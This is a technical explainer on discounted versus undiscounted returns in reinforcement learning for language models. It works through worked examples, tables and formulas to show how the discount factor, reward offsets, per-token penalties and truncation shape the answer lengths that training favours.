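# Discounted and undiscounted returns in reinforcement learning over sequences

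## Text generation as a sequence of decisions

In reinforcement learning, a system takes actions, receives numerical rewards, and changes its behaviour to receive more of them. Training is meant to increase the return, which is the sum of the rewards from a given step onward, weighted by a discount factor γ (gamma). This factor is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. A reward therefore counts less the later it arrives, unless γ = 1, in which case all rewards count equally and the sum is called the undiscounted return.

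Developers of large language models use reinforcement learning after a model has learned to predict text. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, from 2022, as the first case at scale. The model writes answers to prompts, the answers are scored, and an update makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score may come from a reward model, which is a second network trained on human judgements to predict which answers people prefer, or from a verifier, which is a program that checks whether an answer is correct. Either one typically gives a single number after the answer has ended.

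Answers vary widely in length. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions reasoning problems that take from 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer. A discount factor γ below 1 shrinks the final score more for longer answers, so the choice of γ can affect how long the model's answers become.

### States, actions and endings

The usual mathematical frame is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for moving from one state to the next, a rule for rewards, and a discount factor. Text generation fits it as follows:

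- The state is the prompt together with the tokens that the model has written so far.
- The action is the next token. By default the model may choose any token in its vocabulary, which for Meta's Llama 3 means about 128,000 options.
- The transition appends the chosen token to the text, and the longer text is the new state.
- The episode, meaning one run from start to finish, stops when the model produces a special end token or when the text reaches a length limit.

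Yang and colleagues point out that appending a token to a text has exactly one result, unlike actions in most other applications. For example, a robot that sends the same command to its motors twice may end up in two different places. All the randomness in text generation therefore comes from the policy, which is the model itself seen as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability.

In text generation, the policy can end an episode by choosing the end token, whereas in a maze or a board game the environment determines when an episode ends. Training can raise or lower the probability of the end token, so the policy partly controls the length of the episode. The only ending imposed from outside is truncation, which cuts a response off at the length limit. Reward models give unpredictable scores to truncated responses. Lambert describes the common remedy, which is to score only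 responses that reach an end token and penalize the others.

### The return, for any rewards and for one at the end

Number the steps of a response from 0, and let Rₜ₊₁ be the reward that follows the token at step t. The return from step t is then

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

and the sum stops at the last reward of the episode. Some authors write rₜ for the reward that follows the token at step t, which moves the subscripts by one and leaves the numbers alone. The same definition has a shorter form, Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁, which is how most code computes it, working backwards from the end.

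A terminal reward is a reward that arrives only when the sequence ends, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With a terminal reward R, and nothing before it, all but one of the terms vanish. For a response of T tokens, what remains is

Gₜ = γ^(T−t−1) · R

The exponent is the number of tokens after the one at step t. It is zero for the last token, so that token's return is the full reward for any γ.

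In an invented example, the prompt is "How many pencils are there in six boxes of seven?" and the model answers in five tokens: "6", "×7", "=", "42", and the end token. In one version, a grader gives 0.5 after the second token for setting up the right multiplication, and 1 at the end for the right number. In a second version, the grader gives only the final 1.

| Step | Token | Return with both rewards, γ = 1 | Return with both rewards, γ = 0.9 | Return with the terminal reward only, γ = 1 | Return with the terminal reward only, γ = 0.9 |
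|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.106 | 1 | 0.656 |
| 1 | ×7 | 1.5 | 1.229 | 1 | 0.729 |
| 2 | = | 1 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 42 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | end token | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The backward rule gives the entry 1.229 by adding the immediate reward of 0.5 for the token "×7" to 0.9 times the next step's return of 0.81. The step before "×7" has no immediate reward, so its return is 0.9 × 1.229, or 1.106. The two cases have the same returns from the third token on, because the return at each step excludes earlier rewards.

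If the only reward is a terminal reward of 1 and γ = 1, every token has a return of 1, even if the model takes 5,000 tokens to reach the answer. At γ = 0.9, the first token's return is 0.9⁴, or 0.656, if the model takes five tokens, and 0.9⁹, or 0.387, if it takes ten tokens to reach an equally correct answer.

Delay can be measured in tokens, as above, but when a model calls tools or talks to a user, it can also be measured in turns. A turn is one model output followed by one reply from a tool, environment or user. A single turn can contain thousands of tokens, so a discount factor such as γ = 0.99 is hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies per token or per turn. The entire response can also be treated as one action with one reward. Lambert calls this the bandit view, after the slot-machine problems in which each pull pays out immediately. Because there is only one step, γ has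 no effect.

### From returns to updates

The value of a state is the average return the policy gets from that state onward. Suppose that after "6×7=" the model writes "42" eight times out of ten and a wrong number otherwise, then stops. With γ = 1 and a terminal reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the state's value is 0.8. Nobody knows these averages exactly for a real model, so some training methods use a critic, a second learned model that predicts the return from a partial sequence.

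The advantage of an action is the return that followed it minus a baseline, and the natural baseline is the value of the state. In the example, "42" has an advantage of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and a wrong number has an advantage of −0.8. The end token comes between the number and its reward, so at γ = 0.9 the value falls to 0.72 and the advantages become 0.18 and −0.72.

A policy gradient method changes the model's parameters so that tokens with a positive weight become more probable and tokens with a negative weight less so. In symbols, it adds up over the response the terms

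Aₜ · ∇ log π(token at step t | state at step t)

where π is the probability under the policy, the gradient ∇ gives the direction in parameter space that raises the logarithm of that probability, and Aₜ is the weight, usually an advantage. The raw return Gₜ can serve as the weight as well. It makes a noisier one, since every token of every correct answer then gets pushed up, including tokens that made success less likely than it had been. Subtracting a baseline removes much of this noise and leaves the expected update unchanged, provided that the baseline depends only on the state and not on the token chosen there. The reason is that the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1. Raising some of them lowers others, and a constant weight on all of them cancels out on average.

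The discount factor affects the model only through these weights. In the pencil example with a terminal reward, γ = 1 gives all five tokens the same raw return. At γ = 0.9, the opening "6" has about two thirds the weight of the end token before any baseline is subtracted.

### Two training methods, PPO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) came out of work on simulated robots and video games. Ordinary policy gradient methods make one update per batch of data, because repeated updates on the same batch often change the policy destructively. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) made repeated updates workable by limiting the gain from changing the policy. PPO divides the new probability of each action by its old probability and multiplies this ratio by the advantage. It then clips the result, so that moving the ratio beyond a narrow band, for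 instance 0.8 to 1.2, brings no further gain. The return enters through the advantage, which in the paper's simplest estimator is the discounted sum of the rewards observed in a stretch of data, plus the critic's discounted prediction of the return after that stretch, minus the critic's prediction at the start. If the response has ended, there is no later return to predict, and the estimator reduces to Gₜ minus the predicted value. PPO uses γ both in this estimator and in training the critic, which learns to predict discounted returns. Most current implementations use a more elaborate estimator, generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which has a second parameter, λ.

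Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced the method and presented it as a way to save substantial training resources. Removing the critic saves resources because it is typically the same size as the policy, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt, scores each, and uses the group's average as the baseline. It then rescales each score's difference from the average by the spread of the scores. If two of four answers to the pencil question are right, the average is 0.5, and each correct answer has an advantage of 0.5 before rescaling. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, regardless of its position. GRPO therefore uses the reward of the whole response without counting steps, which for a terminal reward amounts to γ = 1, and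 any discounting has to be added.

Many PPO and GRPO runs include a per-token KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. In *Lecture 3* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert computes the penalty at each token as the log-probability under the current policy minus the log-probability under the reference, times a coefficient β. PPO implementations commonly subtract the penalty from the reward at each token, which creates rewards before the end of the sequence for γ to discount. GRPO implementations normally put it in the loss instead, so it is not part of the return.

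### Tasks that end and tasks that do not

Writing an answer is an episodic task because it ends and the next one starts afresh. A game of chess and a trip through a maze are also episodic. A continuing task, such as controlling the temperature of a chemical process or operating a robot over a long working life, has no natural end.

A task that never ends may need a discount factor γ below 1, because an endless sum of rewards can be infinite. Suppose one controller earns a reward of 1 at every step for keeping a process within limits, and another earns 2. Both undiscounted returns are infinite, so they cannot be used to tell which controller is better. At γ = 0.9, the returns are 10 and 20. If rewards are bounded, any γ below 1 keeps the return finite. A response with a length limit always ends, so its return is finite even at γ = 1.

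Finite episodes make γ = 1 permissible for language models, and nearly everyone uses it. Yang and colleagues find it in almost all training frameworks for language models, with other values rarely explored, and Lambert reports that virtually all implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback use it. Much of the rest of reinforcement learning uses a value slightly below 1, such as 0.99, even for many tasks that end, including video games. Finite episodes alone therefore do not explain the difference. To choose between the two conventions, a developer training a language model needs to know how a value below 1 would change the model's answers and whether the case for γ = 1 still holds when the model acts over many turns.

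## How much a distant reward counts at a given discount factor

A reward k steps away contributes γ^k of its full size to the return. At γ = 0.99, each step removes 1% of what is left, so after 500 tokens only 0.66% of the reward remains (0.99^500).

### Half-life and effective horizon

Two summary figures turn γ into a number of steps. The half-life is the delay h at which a reward counts half. Setting γ^h = ½ and taking logarithms gives

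h = ln 2 / (−ln γ)

which is close to 0.69/(1−γ) when γ is near 1. At γ = 0.99, the half-life is 69 steps.

The other figure is the sum of all the weights, S = 1 + γ + γ² + … Everything after the leading 1 is γ times the whole sum, so S = 1 + γS, and therefore

S = 1/(1−γ)

A reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted return of 1/(1−γ), the same as the undiscounted sum of that reward over 1/(1−γ) steps. Many authors therefore call 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon.

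| γ | Share left after 100 steps | After 1,000 | After 10,000 | After 32,000 | Half-life (steps) | Effective horizon (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.003% | <0.001% | <0.001% | <0.001% | 6.6 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 36.6% | 0.004% | <0.001% | <0.001% | 69 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% | <0.001% | 693 | 1,000 |
| 0.9999 | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 4.1% | 6,931 | 10,000 |
| 0.99999 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 72.6% | 69,314 | 100,000 |

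The same percentages recur along the table's diagonals because, for γ near 1, the weight is approximately e^(−x), where x is the delay k divided by the effective horizon 1/(1−γ). A reasoning answer of 32,000 tokens is 3.2 horizons long at γ = 0.9999, so the final reward has a weight of about 4% at the first token. When training uses a critic, the parameter λ can add a similar decay, which the table does not include.

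Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count, despite the name. A reward exactly one horizon away keeps about 37% of its weight, and in an endless stream of equal rewards, those beyond the horizon make up about 37% of the discounted total. Rewards inside the horizon are also discounted. With a terminal reward, each token's return is that reward multiplied by a single weight. In a 5,000-token answer at γ = 0.9999, the first token loses 39% of the reward, even though the answer fills only half the horizon. The half-life suits a terminal reward better because it describes how a single reward fades. It can mislead when rewards arrive throughout the sequence, since half of the total weight in an endless stream of equal rewards lies beyond the half-life.

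Definitions of the horizon also vary. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) varied the horizon length h in a task where a network labelled handwritten digits and received an immediate reward for each. They set γ = 1 − 2/(h+1), which gives the discount weights the same mean delay as an evenly weighted window of h steps, since γ/(1−γ) = (h−1)/2. Under this definition, γ = 0.99 has a horizon of 199 steps, about twice the usual 100.

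The usual definition of the horizon is still useful as a rough warning that agents may do worse on longer episodes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) reports that agents trained at γ = 0.99 to adjust a search algorithm's settings while it runs tended to do worse once episodes were longer than the 100-step horizon. The longer episodes also came with larger problems, so this pattern alone cannot show that the horizon was the cause.

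### Choosing γ for a given distance

The calculation also runs backwards. To keep a share s of a reward at a distance of d steps, solve γ^d = s:

γ = s^(1/d)

| Distance | γ that keeps 1% | γ that keeps 50% | γ that keeps 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 0.9954 | 0.99931 | 0.999895 |
| 10,000 steps | 0.99954 | 0.999931 | 0.9999895 |
| 32,000 steps | 0.999856 | 0.9999783 | 0.9999967 |

The digits after the nines in a discount factor matter because its distance from 1 determines how quickly a reward's weight shrinks with delay. Truncating 0.9999783 to 0.9999 reduces the weight of a reward 32,000 steps away from 50% to 4% of its full value.

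Which distance to plug in depends on what the developer wants to protect. For a reward of 1 on success and 0 otherwise, *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves a simple bound. If the reward arrives after at most H steps, then

γ^H · Pr(success) ≤ expected discounted return ≤ Pr(success)

A failed episode returns 0 and a successful one returns between γ^H and 1, so the expected return lies between γ^H times the success rate and the success rate. At γ = 0.9999 and H = 32,000, a model that succeeds 80% of the time could have an expected return from 3% to 80%, depending on how long its successful answers are. To keep the expected return within 5% of the success rate at any length up to H, γ^H must be at least 0.95. For 32,000 steps, γ must then be at least 0.9999984.

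### A discount set from response lengths

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, chose γ from measured response lengths, though for a different purpose. They trained a model that estimates, at each token, how much of a response is still to come. Its training data were finished responses from a fixed language model. They gave every token a reward of −(1−γ) and the end of the response a reward of 0. With l tokens still to come, the return is −(1−γ) times the sum of the first l weights. That sum is (1−γ^l)/(1−γ), so the factors cancel and the target becomes

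−(1 − γ^l)

The target is near 0 when the response is about to end and near −1 when many tokens remain. It fits lengths from a few tokens to more than 32,000 into a fixed range. In the paper's comparison, it gave a lower average length error than the raw count, the count divided by the maximum, or the logarithm of the count.

Zhang and colleagues chose γ so that 1 − γ^L = 0.99, where L is the 99th-percentile response length. This is the formula above with s = 0.01. They used γ = 0.997 for Qwen2.5 models and 0.9998 for Qwen3. If both values follow the rule exactly, they correspond to 99th-percentile lengths of about 1,500 and 23,000 tokens.

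They also varied γ and measured the prediction error at the start of a response and at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through. Larger values of γ predicted better early, and smaller values better near the end. The target formula accounts for this:

| Tokens still to come | Target at γ = 0.997 | Target at γ = 0.9998 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.030 | −0.002 |
| 20 | −0.058 | −0.004 |
| 10,000 | −1.000 | −0.865 |
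| 11,000 | −1.000 | −0.889 |

At γ = 0.997, the targets for 10,000 and 11,000 tokens are practically identical, so the model can't learn the difference from them. At γ = 0.9998, those targets are distinct, but the targets for 10 and 20 tokens are close together. The paper explains the effect of γ inconsistently. When defining the target, it states that a larger γ preserves more resolution over long continuations, but when discussing the experiment, it states that a larger γ compresses them more. The formula supports the first explanation.

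Converting a prediction back into tokens biases the estimate downward. Suppose a response is equally likely to have 1,000 or 9,000 tokens left, an average of 5,000. At γ = 0.9998, the average target converts back to about 3,550 tokens. The target changes less with each additional token, so the longer outcome affects the average less than its length would warrant. Zhang and colleagues prove that the converted figure is always too low unless the remaining length is certain.

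The percentile rule would be a poor default for training on a terminal reward. It helps prediction by spreading the targets across almost the whole range from 0 to −1, but under the same γ a terminal reward would keep only 1% of its size at the 99th-percentile length. A discount this steep would strongly affect which answer lengths the training favours. Keeping 99% of the reward at 23,000 tokens requires γ = 0.9999996.

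### Tokens, turns and seconds

If a turn has n tokens, a discount per turn and a discount per token agree when

γ(token) = γ(turn)^(1/n)

If each turn is 500 tokens long, a discount factor of 0.95 per turn is equivalent to 0.95^(1/500), or about 0.9999, per token. With either factor, a reward 20 turns (10,000 tokens) away counts for a little over a third of its value. If 0.95 were applied to each token by mistake, a reward only 100 tokens away would count for under 1% of its value.

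A per-turn discount is equivalent to a per-token discount only when all turns have the same length. A discount factor of 0.95 per turn reduces the weight of a later reward by 5% for each turn, whether the turn has 50 tokens or 5,000. A factor of 0.9999 per token reduces it by 0.5% over the 50-token turn and by 39% over the 5,000-token turn.

Changing the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, has a similar effect. If one tokeniser turns an answer into 10,000 tokens and another turns the same text into 12,500, the share of a reward left after discounting over the full length falls from 37% to 29% at γ = 0.9999. To restore the original share, the developer would raise γ to 0.9999^0.8, or about 0.99992. A value of γ copied from another model's training run may therefore need converting even if both runs count delay in tokens.

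Control engineers face the same problem when they change the duration of a step. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), on the control of a type of rocket engine, describes fixing the horizon in physical time and setting 1/(1−γ) equal to the horizon divided by the step duration. In one setup, a horizon of 100 time units and steps of 10 gave γ = 0.9. With steps of 1 unit, the same rule would give 0.99. The exact conversion, 0.9^(1/10), gives 0.9895. The results differ because the rule preserves the sum of the weights times the step duration, rather than the weight at each point in time. The difference vanishes as γ approaches 1. With either conversion, shorter steps put more actions within the same horizon, which makes it harder to work out which of them earned the reward.

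A figure in seconds still depends on whether it is a half-life or an effective horizon. When OpenAI (2018) announced OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, it reported raising γ during training from 0.998, a half-life of 46 seconds, to 0.9997, a half-life of five minutes. The game ran at 30 frames per second and the system observed every fourth frame, so a step lasted 0.133 seconds. At γ = 0.998, the half-life is 346 steps, or 46 seconds. The later paper on the system, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), used the effective horizon instead and gave 180 seconds for γ = 0.9993. The effective horizon at the earlier setting of 0.9997 is 7.4 minutes, while its half-life is five minutes. The paper's figures also reflect rounding, since a γ of exactly 0.9993 gives 190 seconds.

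### Discounting as a constant chance of stopping

Discounting has an exact equivalent in which every reward counts in full but the process may be cut short. After each reward, let the process stop with probability 1−γ and continue with probability γ, regardless of what has happened so far. Write N for the number of rewards it pays out before stopping. The process pays the reward Rₖ₊₁ only if it has survived k chances to stop, so

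Pr(N > k) = γ^k

The undiscounted total is the sum of all rewards Rₖ₊₁ with k < N. Because stopping is independent of the rewards, the expected contribution of each is its survival probability times its average size. Adding these up gives

E[total] = Σ γ^k · E[Rₖ₊₁] = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

which is the expected discounted return. If rewards are bounded, the argument also covers processes that would otherwise run for ever.

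The effective horizon is therefore the average number of rewards the process produces before it stops. Conventions differ by one here too. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) counts lifetimes from 0, so it finds a mean of 19 periods at a discount factor of 0.95, where the sum of the weights is 20.

The discounted return and the return under random stopping agree only on average. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 after 10,000 steps and γ = 0.9999, its discounted return is always 0.37. With random stopping, 37% of runs have a return of 1 and the rest have a return of 0.

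*Blackwell-Optimal Strategies in Priority Mean-Payoff Games* (2010) traces the idea of discounting as random termination to Lloyd Shapley, who let the probability of stopping vary with the state of the game. A single γ assumes that this probability is constant. In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) give engine failure and somebody shutting down a robot as examples of external events that justify modelling termination as random, but caution that a constant γ may be inaccurate where termination depends on states or actions.

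If γ is the probability that a process survives each step, it can be calculated from a machine's service life. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers a process with one decision per hour and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. Twenty years are about 175,000 hours, so γ is 0.7^(1/175,000), or about 0.999998. The common default of 0.99 would describe a machine that lasts 100 hours on average.

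Uncertainty about the stopping rate also changes the shape of the discount curve. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives a hyperbolic discount by assuming that the rate is constant but unknown and averaging over a gamma distribution of possible rates. This curve falls quickly at first and then more slowly than it would under any fixed γ, because a process that has already lasted a long time probably has a low stopping rate.

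In ordinary training, a language model writing an answer faces neither kind of random interruption, because it generates the end token itself and truncation happens at a fixed length. Truncation is like giving rewards a weight of 1 up to the limit and 0 beyond it, which no value of γ can reproduce.

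## How discounting changes which sequence length is preferred

A terminal reward R at the end of a response of T tokens is worth γ^(T−1) · R at the first token. If all responses had the same length, the factor γ^(T−1) would be constant and couldn't change which policy has the highest return, as *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* proves for episodes of fixed length. But a language model's responses differ in length, so discounting favours short responses when R is positive and long ones when R is negative.

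### Positive and negative rewards

When γ is below 1, delay moves any reward closer to zero. This lowers the return if the reward is positive and raises it if the reward is negative. At γ = 0.999:

| Terminal reward | Return if T = 500 | Return if T = 2,000 | Length with the higher return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.14 | shorter |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | neither |
| −1 | −0.61 | −0.14 | longer |

*Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* (2021) deliberately combines discounting with a positive final reward to favor fewer, longer actions, which help the agent explore. The agent chooses how long each action lasts as well as the action itself. *ProCredit* (2026) calls the same effect in multi-turn tasks a "length tax", because each extra turn multiplies every later reward by γ.

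Discounting a negative final reward favours longer sequences, which can be useful. In a standard control exercise, a cart has to keep a pole upright, and the only reward is −1 when the pole falls. With γ below 1, the return rises towards zero the longer the pole stays up, as intended. A language model that receives −1 for a wrong answer has the same incentive to delay the end, so if it is likely to be wrong, it can raise its return by writing filler first.

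A similar asymmetry can arise even at γ = 1. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it consistently failed to solve, so every response received a reward of −0.5. Its responses grew longer as the loss fell. They attribute this to the parameter λ. When λ is below 1, the terminal reward has little influence on tokens far from the end, so a penalty has a smaller average effect per token in a longer response. The derivation assumes that the critic still underestimates the penalty. If the critic predicted −0.5 exactly, the advantages would be close to zero and would barely affect length in either direction.

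### Adding a constant to the rewards

At γ = 1, it makes no difference whether a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, or a correct answer earns 0 and a wrong one −1. The expected return is the success rate p in the first case and p − 1 in the second, so both scorings rank policies by accuracy. Below 1, the rankings can differ:

| Policy | Scored 1/0, γ = 1 | Scored 0/−1, γ = 1 | Scored 1/0, γ = 0.999 | Scored 0/−1, γ = 0.999 |
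|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% correct, 500 tokens | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.425 | −0.182 |
| 70% correct, 2,000 tokens | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.095 | −0.041 |
| Never correct, 2,000 tokens | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.135 |

With γ = 0.999, the short policy has the highest return when success scores 1 and failure scores 0. When success scores 0 and failure scores −1, its return is the lowest, below even that of a policy that always fails after 2,000 tokens. The ranking changes because adding a constant c to the terminal reward adds c·γ^(T−1) to the return, and this amount depends on the sequence length T unless γ = 1.

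If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a policy that is correct with probability p and always produces answers of length T has an expected return of (2p − 1)·γ^(T−1). Discounting then favours shorter answers on prompts where the model is right more than half the time and longer answers where it is right less than half the time. *GRPO-LEAD* (2025) avoids this by adjusting the reward for length only when the answer is correct, so a wrong answer earns −1 at any length.

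Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the state is harmless if it is done after discounting. But if a developer subtracts the average score from the rewards before discounting them, below-average answers get negative rewards, and discounting favours making those answers longer.

In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to the reward at every token adds c/(1−γ) to every return and changes no ranking. In an episode of T tokens, it adds c·(1−γ^T)/(1−γ), or cT at γ = 1, so a positive constant favors longer episodes even without discounting. To raise every return by exactly c at γ < 1, a developer would have to add c·(1−γ) to the reward at each token before the last and c at the last. After discounting, the earlier additions contribute c·(1−γ^(T−1)) and the last contributes the remaining c·γ^(T−1).

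### How much length an increase in accuracy can justify

Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and that each policy writes answers of one fixed length. A policy with success rate p and length T has an expected return of p·γ^(T−1). For two policies with success rates p1 and p2 and lengths T1 and T2, the returns are equal when

p2 · γ^(T2−1) = p1 · γ^(T1−1)

Dividing and taking logarithms gives the extra length at which they break even:

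T2 − T1 = ln(p2/p1) / (−ln γ)

For example, one policy might be correct 60% of the time using 1,000 tokens, while another is correct 66% of the time using 5,000. The second uses 4,000 more tokens to gain 6 percentage points of accuracy.

| γ | Break-even extra tokens | Return of 60% at 1,000 tokens | Return of 66% at 5,000 tokens | Higher return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 953 | 0.543 | 0.400 | 60% policy |
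| 0.99999 | 9,531 | 0.594 | 0.628 | 66% policy |
| 1 | no limit | 0.600 | 0.660 | 66% policy |

The preference switches at γ ≈ 0.999976.

The break-even length depends on the ratio of the success rates, not the difference between them. At γ = 0.9999, a rise from 10% to 16% justifies about 4,700 extra tokens, while a rise from 90% to 96% justifies only 645. Doubling the success rate always justifies one extra half-life, which is 6,931 tokens at this γ. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, a policy that is right 90% of the time can justify at most 1,054 extra tokens, compared with about 23,000 for one that is right 10% of the time. The same discount therefore allows much more extra reasoning on hard prompts than on easy ones, provided that the reasoning raises accuracy.

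Real policies produce answers of varying length, so γ^(T−1) has to be averaged over the correct answers. This average is higher than the value of γ^(T−1) at their average length. At γ = 0.9999, a correct answer of 5,000 tokens has a return of 0.607. If half of the correct answers take 2,000 tokens and half take 8,000, the average length is still 5,000, but the average return is 0.634. The formula is therefore only approximate when lengths vary widely.

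The lengths of wrong answers do not affect the calculation, because those answers earn zero reward. Wrong answers are often much longer than correct ones, so a developer who estimated the effect of γ from the average length of all logged responses would overestimate how much discounting reduces the reward. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports that on MATH, a set of competition problems, wrong answers averaged over 6,000 tokens and correct ones under 3,000 for both models it tested.

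Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example in which setting γ too low favors a less accurate policy. One policy always succeeds but ends at step 3 or step 4. Another ends at step 2 and succeeds with probability p. If p is 0.8 and the reliable policy ends at each step half the time, the faster policy has the higher return when γ is below about 0.86.

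### A discount compared with a cost per token

Instead of discounting, a developer can subtract a fixed penalty c for every token. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) analyses such a penalty for a model whose accuracy is a smooth function of length, Acc(L). The return is Acc(L) − cL, which is highest where one more token adds c to the accuracy. One more token adds nothing at the length where accuracy peaks, so any positive penalty makes the best length shorter than the most accurate length.

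Discounting also favors a length shorter than the most accurate one. The return Acc(L)·γ^(L−1) is highest where one more token raises accuracy by a fraction −ln γ of its current level, so accuracy is still rising at that length. The loss of accuracy shrinks as γ approaches 1, but if the accuracy curve is smooth, some loss remains for any γ below 1. Ayoub and colleagues prove that a γ below 1 can preserve full accuracy, but their proof requires a finite set of policies. In a finite set, the most accurate policies beat the rest by some minimum margin, and a γ close enough to 1 is too weak a discount to outweigh it.

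Ayoub and colleagues also state that a small negative reward per step is equivalent to discounting in their setting, where a verifier gives 1 or 0 at the end. The idea comes from shortest path problems, where it is correct. *Stochastic control up to a hitting time* (2008) considers a process that costs 1 per step until it reaches a target after τ steps. With a discount factor α, the expected total cost is

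(1 − E[α^τ]) / (1 − α)

Minimising this cost is the same as maximising E[α^τ], the expected discounted value of a reward of 1 on arrival. As α approaches 1, this cost approaches E[τ], the expected number of steps. A run that never arrives keeps incurring costs forever, so it has the highest possible total cost, which would be infinite without discounting. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Hansen, 2012) defines the undiscounted problem as finding the lowest-cost policy that reaches the goal with probability 1, which excludes policies with any chance of failure.

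A language model, however, can stop the cost without reaching the goal, by writing a wrong answer and the end token. Let L be the average length of correct answers and F the average length of wrong ones. Ayoub and colleagues show that, for γ close to 1, the discounted return is approximately

p − (1−γ) · p · (L−1)

With a cost of c per token and no discount, the return is exactly

p − c · p · L − c · (1−p) · F

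If c = 1 − γ, the first two terms of the two expressions are almost the same. The third term, the cost of failed answers, has no counterpart under the discount. The following table shows the return of a single answer at γ = 0.9999 and at the matching cost of 0.0001 per token:

| Length | Correct, discounted | Correct, with cost | Wrong, discounted | Wrong, with cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.905 | 0.900 | 0 | −0.100 |
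| 5,000 | 0.607 | 0.500 | 0 | −0.500 |
| 10,000 | 0.368 | 0 | 0 | −1.000 |
| 20,000 | 0.135 | −1.000 | 0 | −2.000 |

Discounting and a length penalty give correct answers similar scores at 1,000 tokens, a tenth of the effective horizon, but very different scores beyond about half the horizon. Under discounting, a correct answer always scores above a wrong one, but under the length penalty, a correct answer of 20,000 tokens scores far below a short wrong one.

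A per-token penalty can make giving up better than trying, because it also applies to failed attempts. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, and a model can either spend 8,000 tokens on a hard problem for a 5% chance of success or write a wrong answer in 10 tokens. With a penalty of c = 0.00001 per token and no discounting, trying has an expected return of 0.05 − 0.08 = −0.03 and giving up has a return of −0.0001. With γ = 0.99999 and no penalty, trying has an expected return of 0.046 and giving up has a return of 0. Trying is therefore better under discounting whenever it has any chance of success, while under the penalty it must raise the chance of success by more than c times the extra tokens.

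Discounting and a per-token penalty can favour different policies, however close γ is to 1 and however small the penalty is. Suppose that two policies are both correct half the time. One uses 1,000 tokens when it is right and 9,000 when it is wrong, and the other always uses 2,000. Discounting favours the first policy because its correct answers are shorter, while the penalty favours the second because it averages 2,000 tokens rather than 5,000. Sufficiently weak discounting or a sufficiently small penalty still puts accuracy first, but among equally accurate policies, discounting minimises the average length of correct answers and the penalty minimises the average length of all answers. The two agree if every answer is correct or if failed answers have the same average length under every policy.

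The failure term can be large in practice. Fatemi and colleagues list the numbers and average lengths of correct and wrong answers for several models. For the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1, 17% of the answers on the MATH500 benchmark were wrong, but they contained 40% of all tokens. On the harder 2024 AIME problems, 70% of the answers were wrong, and they contained 82% of the tokens. Wrong answers would therefore receive 40% of the total per-token penalty on MATH500 and 82% on AIME.

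*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) deliberately gives shorter answers a higher reward only among the correct responses to a question. A discount with 1/0 scoring does the same automatically. But it gives no direct incentive to shorten failed answers, so a response that repeats itself until it reaches the length limit scores no worse than a brief mistake. A developer who mainly wants to save computation on failed attempts might therefore prefer a length penalty that also applies to failures.

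### Truncation as a deadline

*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) writes truncation as a single reward, which is 1 if the answer is correct and within the length limit, and 0 otherwise. At γ = 1, the expected return is then the probability that the answer is correct and within the limit.

Without discounting, length doesn't affect the reward for a correct answer that finishes within the token limit, but an answer that exceeds the limit earns nothing. Undiscounted training can therefore still favour shorter answers. Suppose that the limit is 8,192 tokens. One policy always finishes and is correct 60% of the time, so its return is 0.60. Another would be correct 66% of the time without a limit, but 15% of its correct answers would exceed 8,192 tokens. Its return is 0.66 × 0.85 = 0.561, so training favours the first policy.

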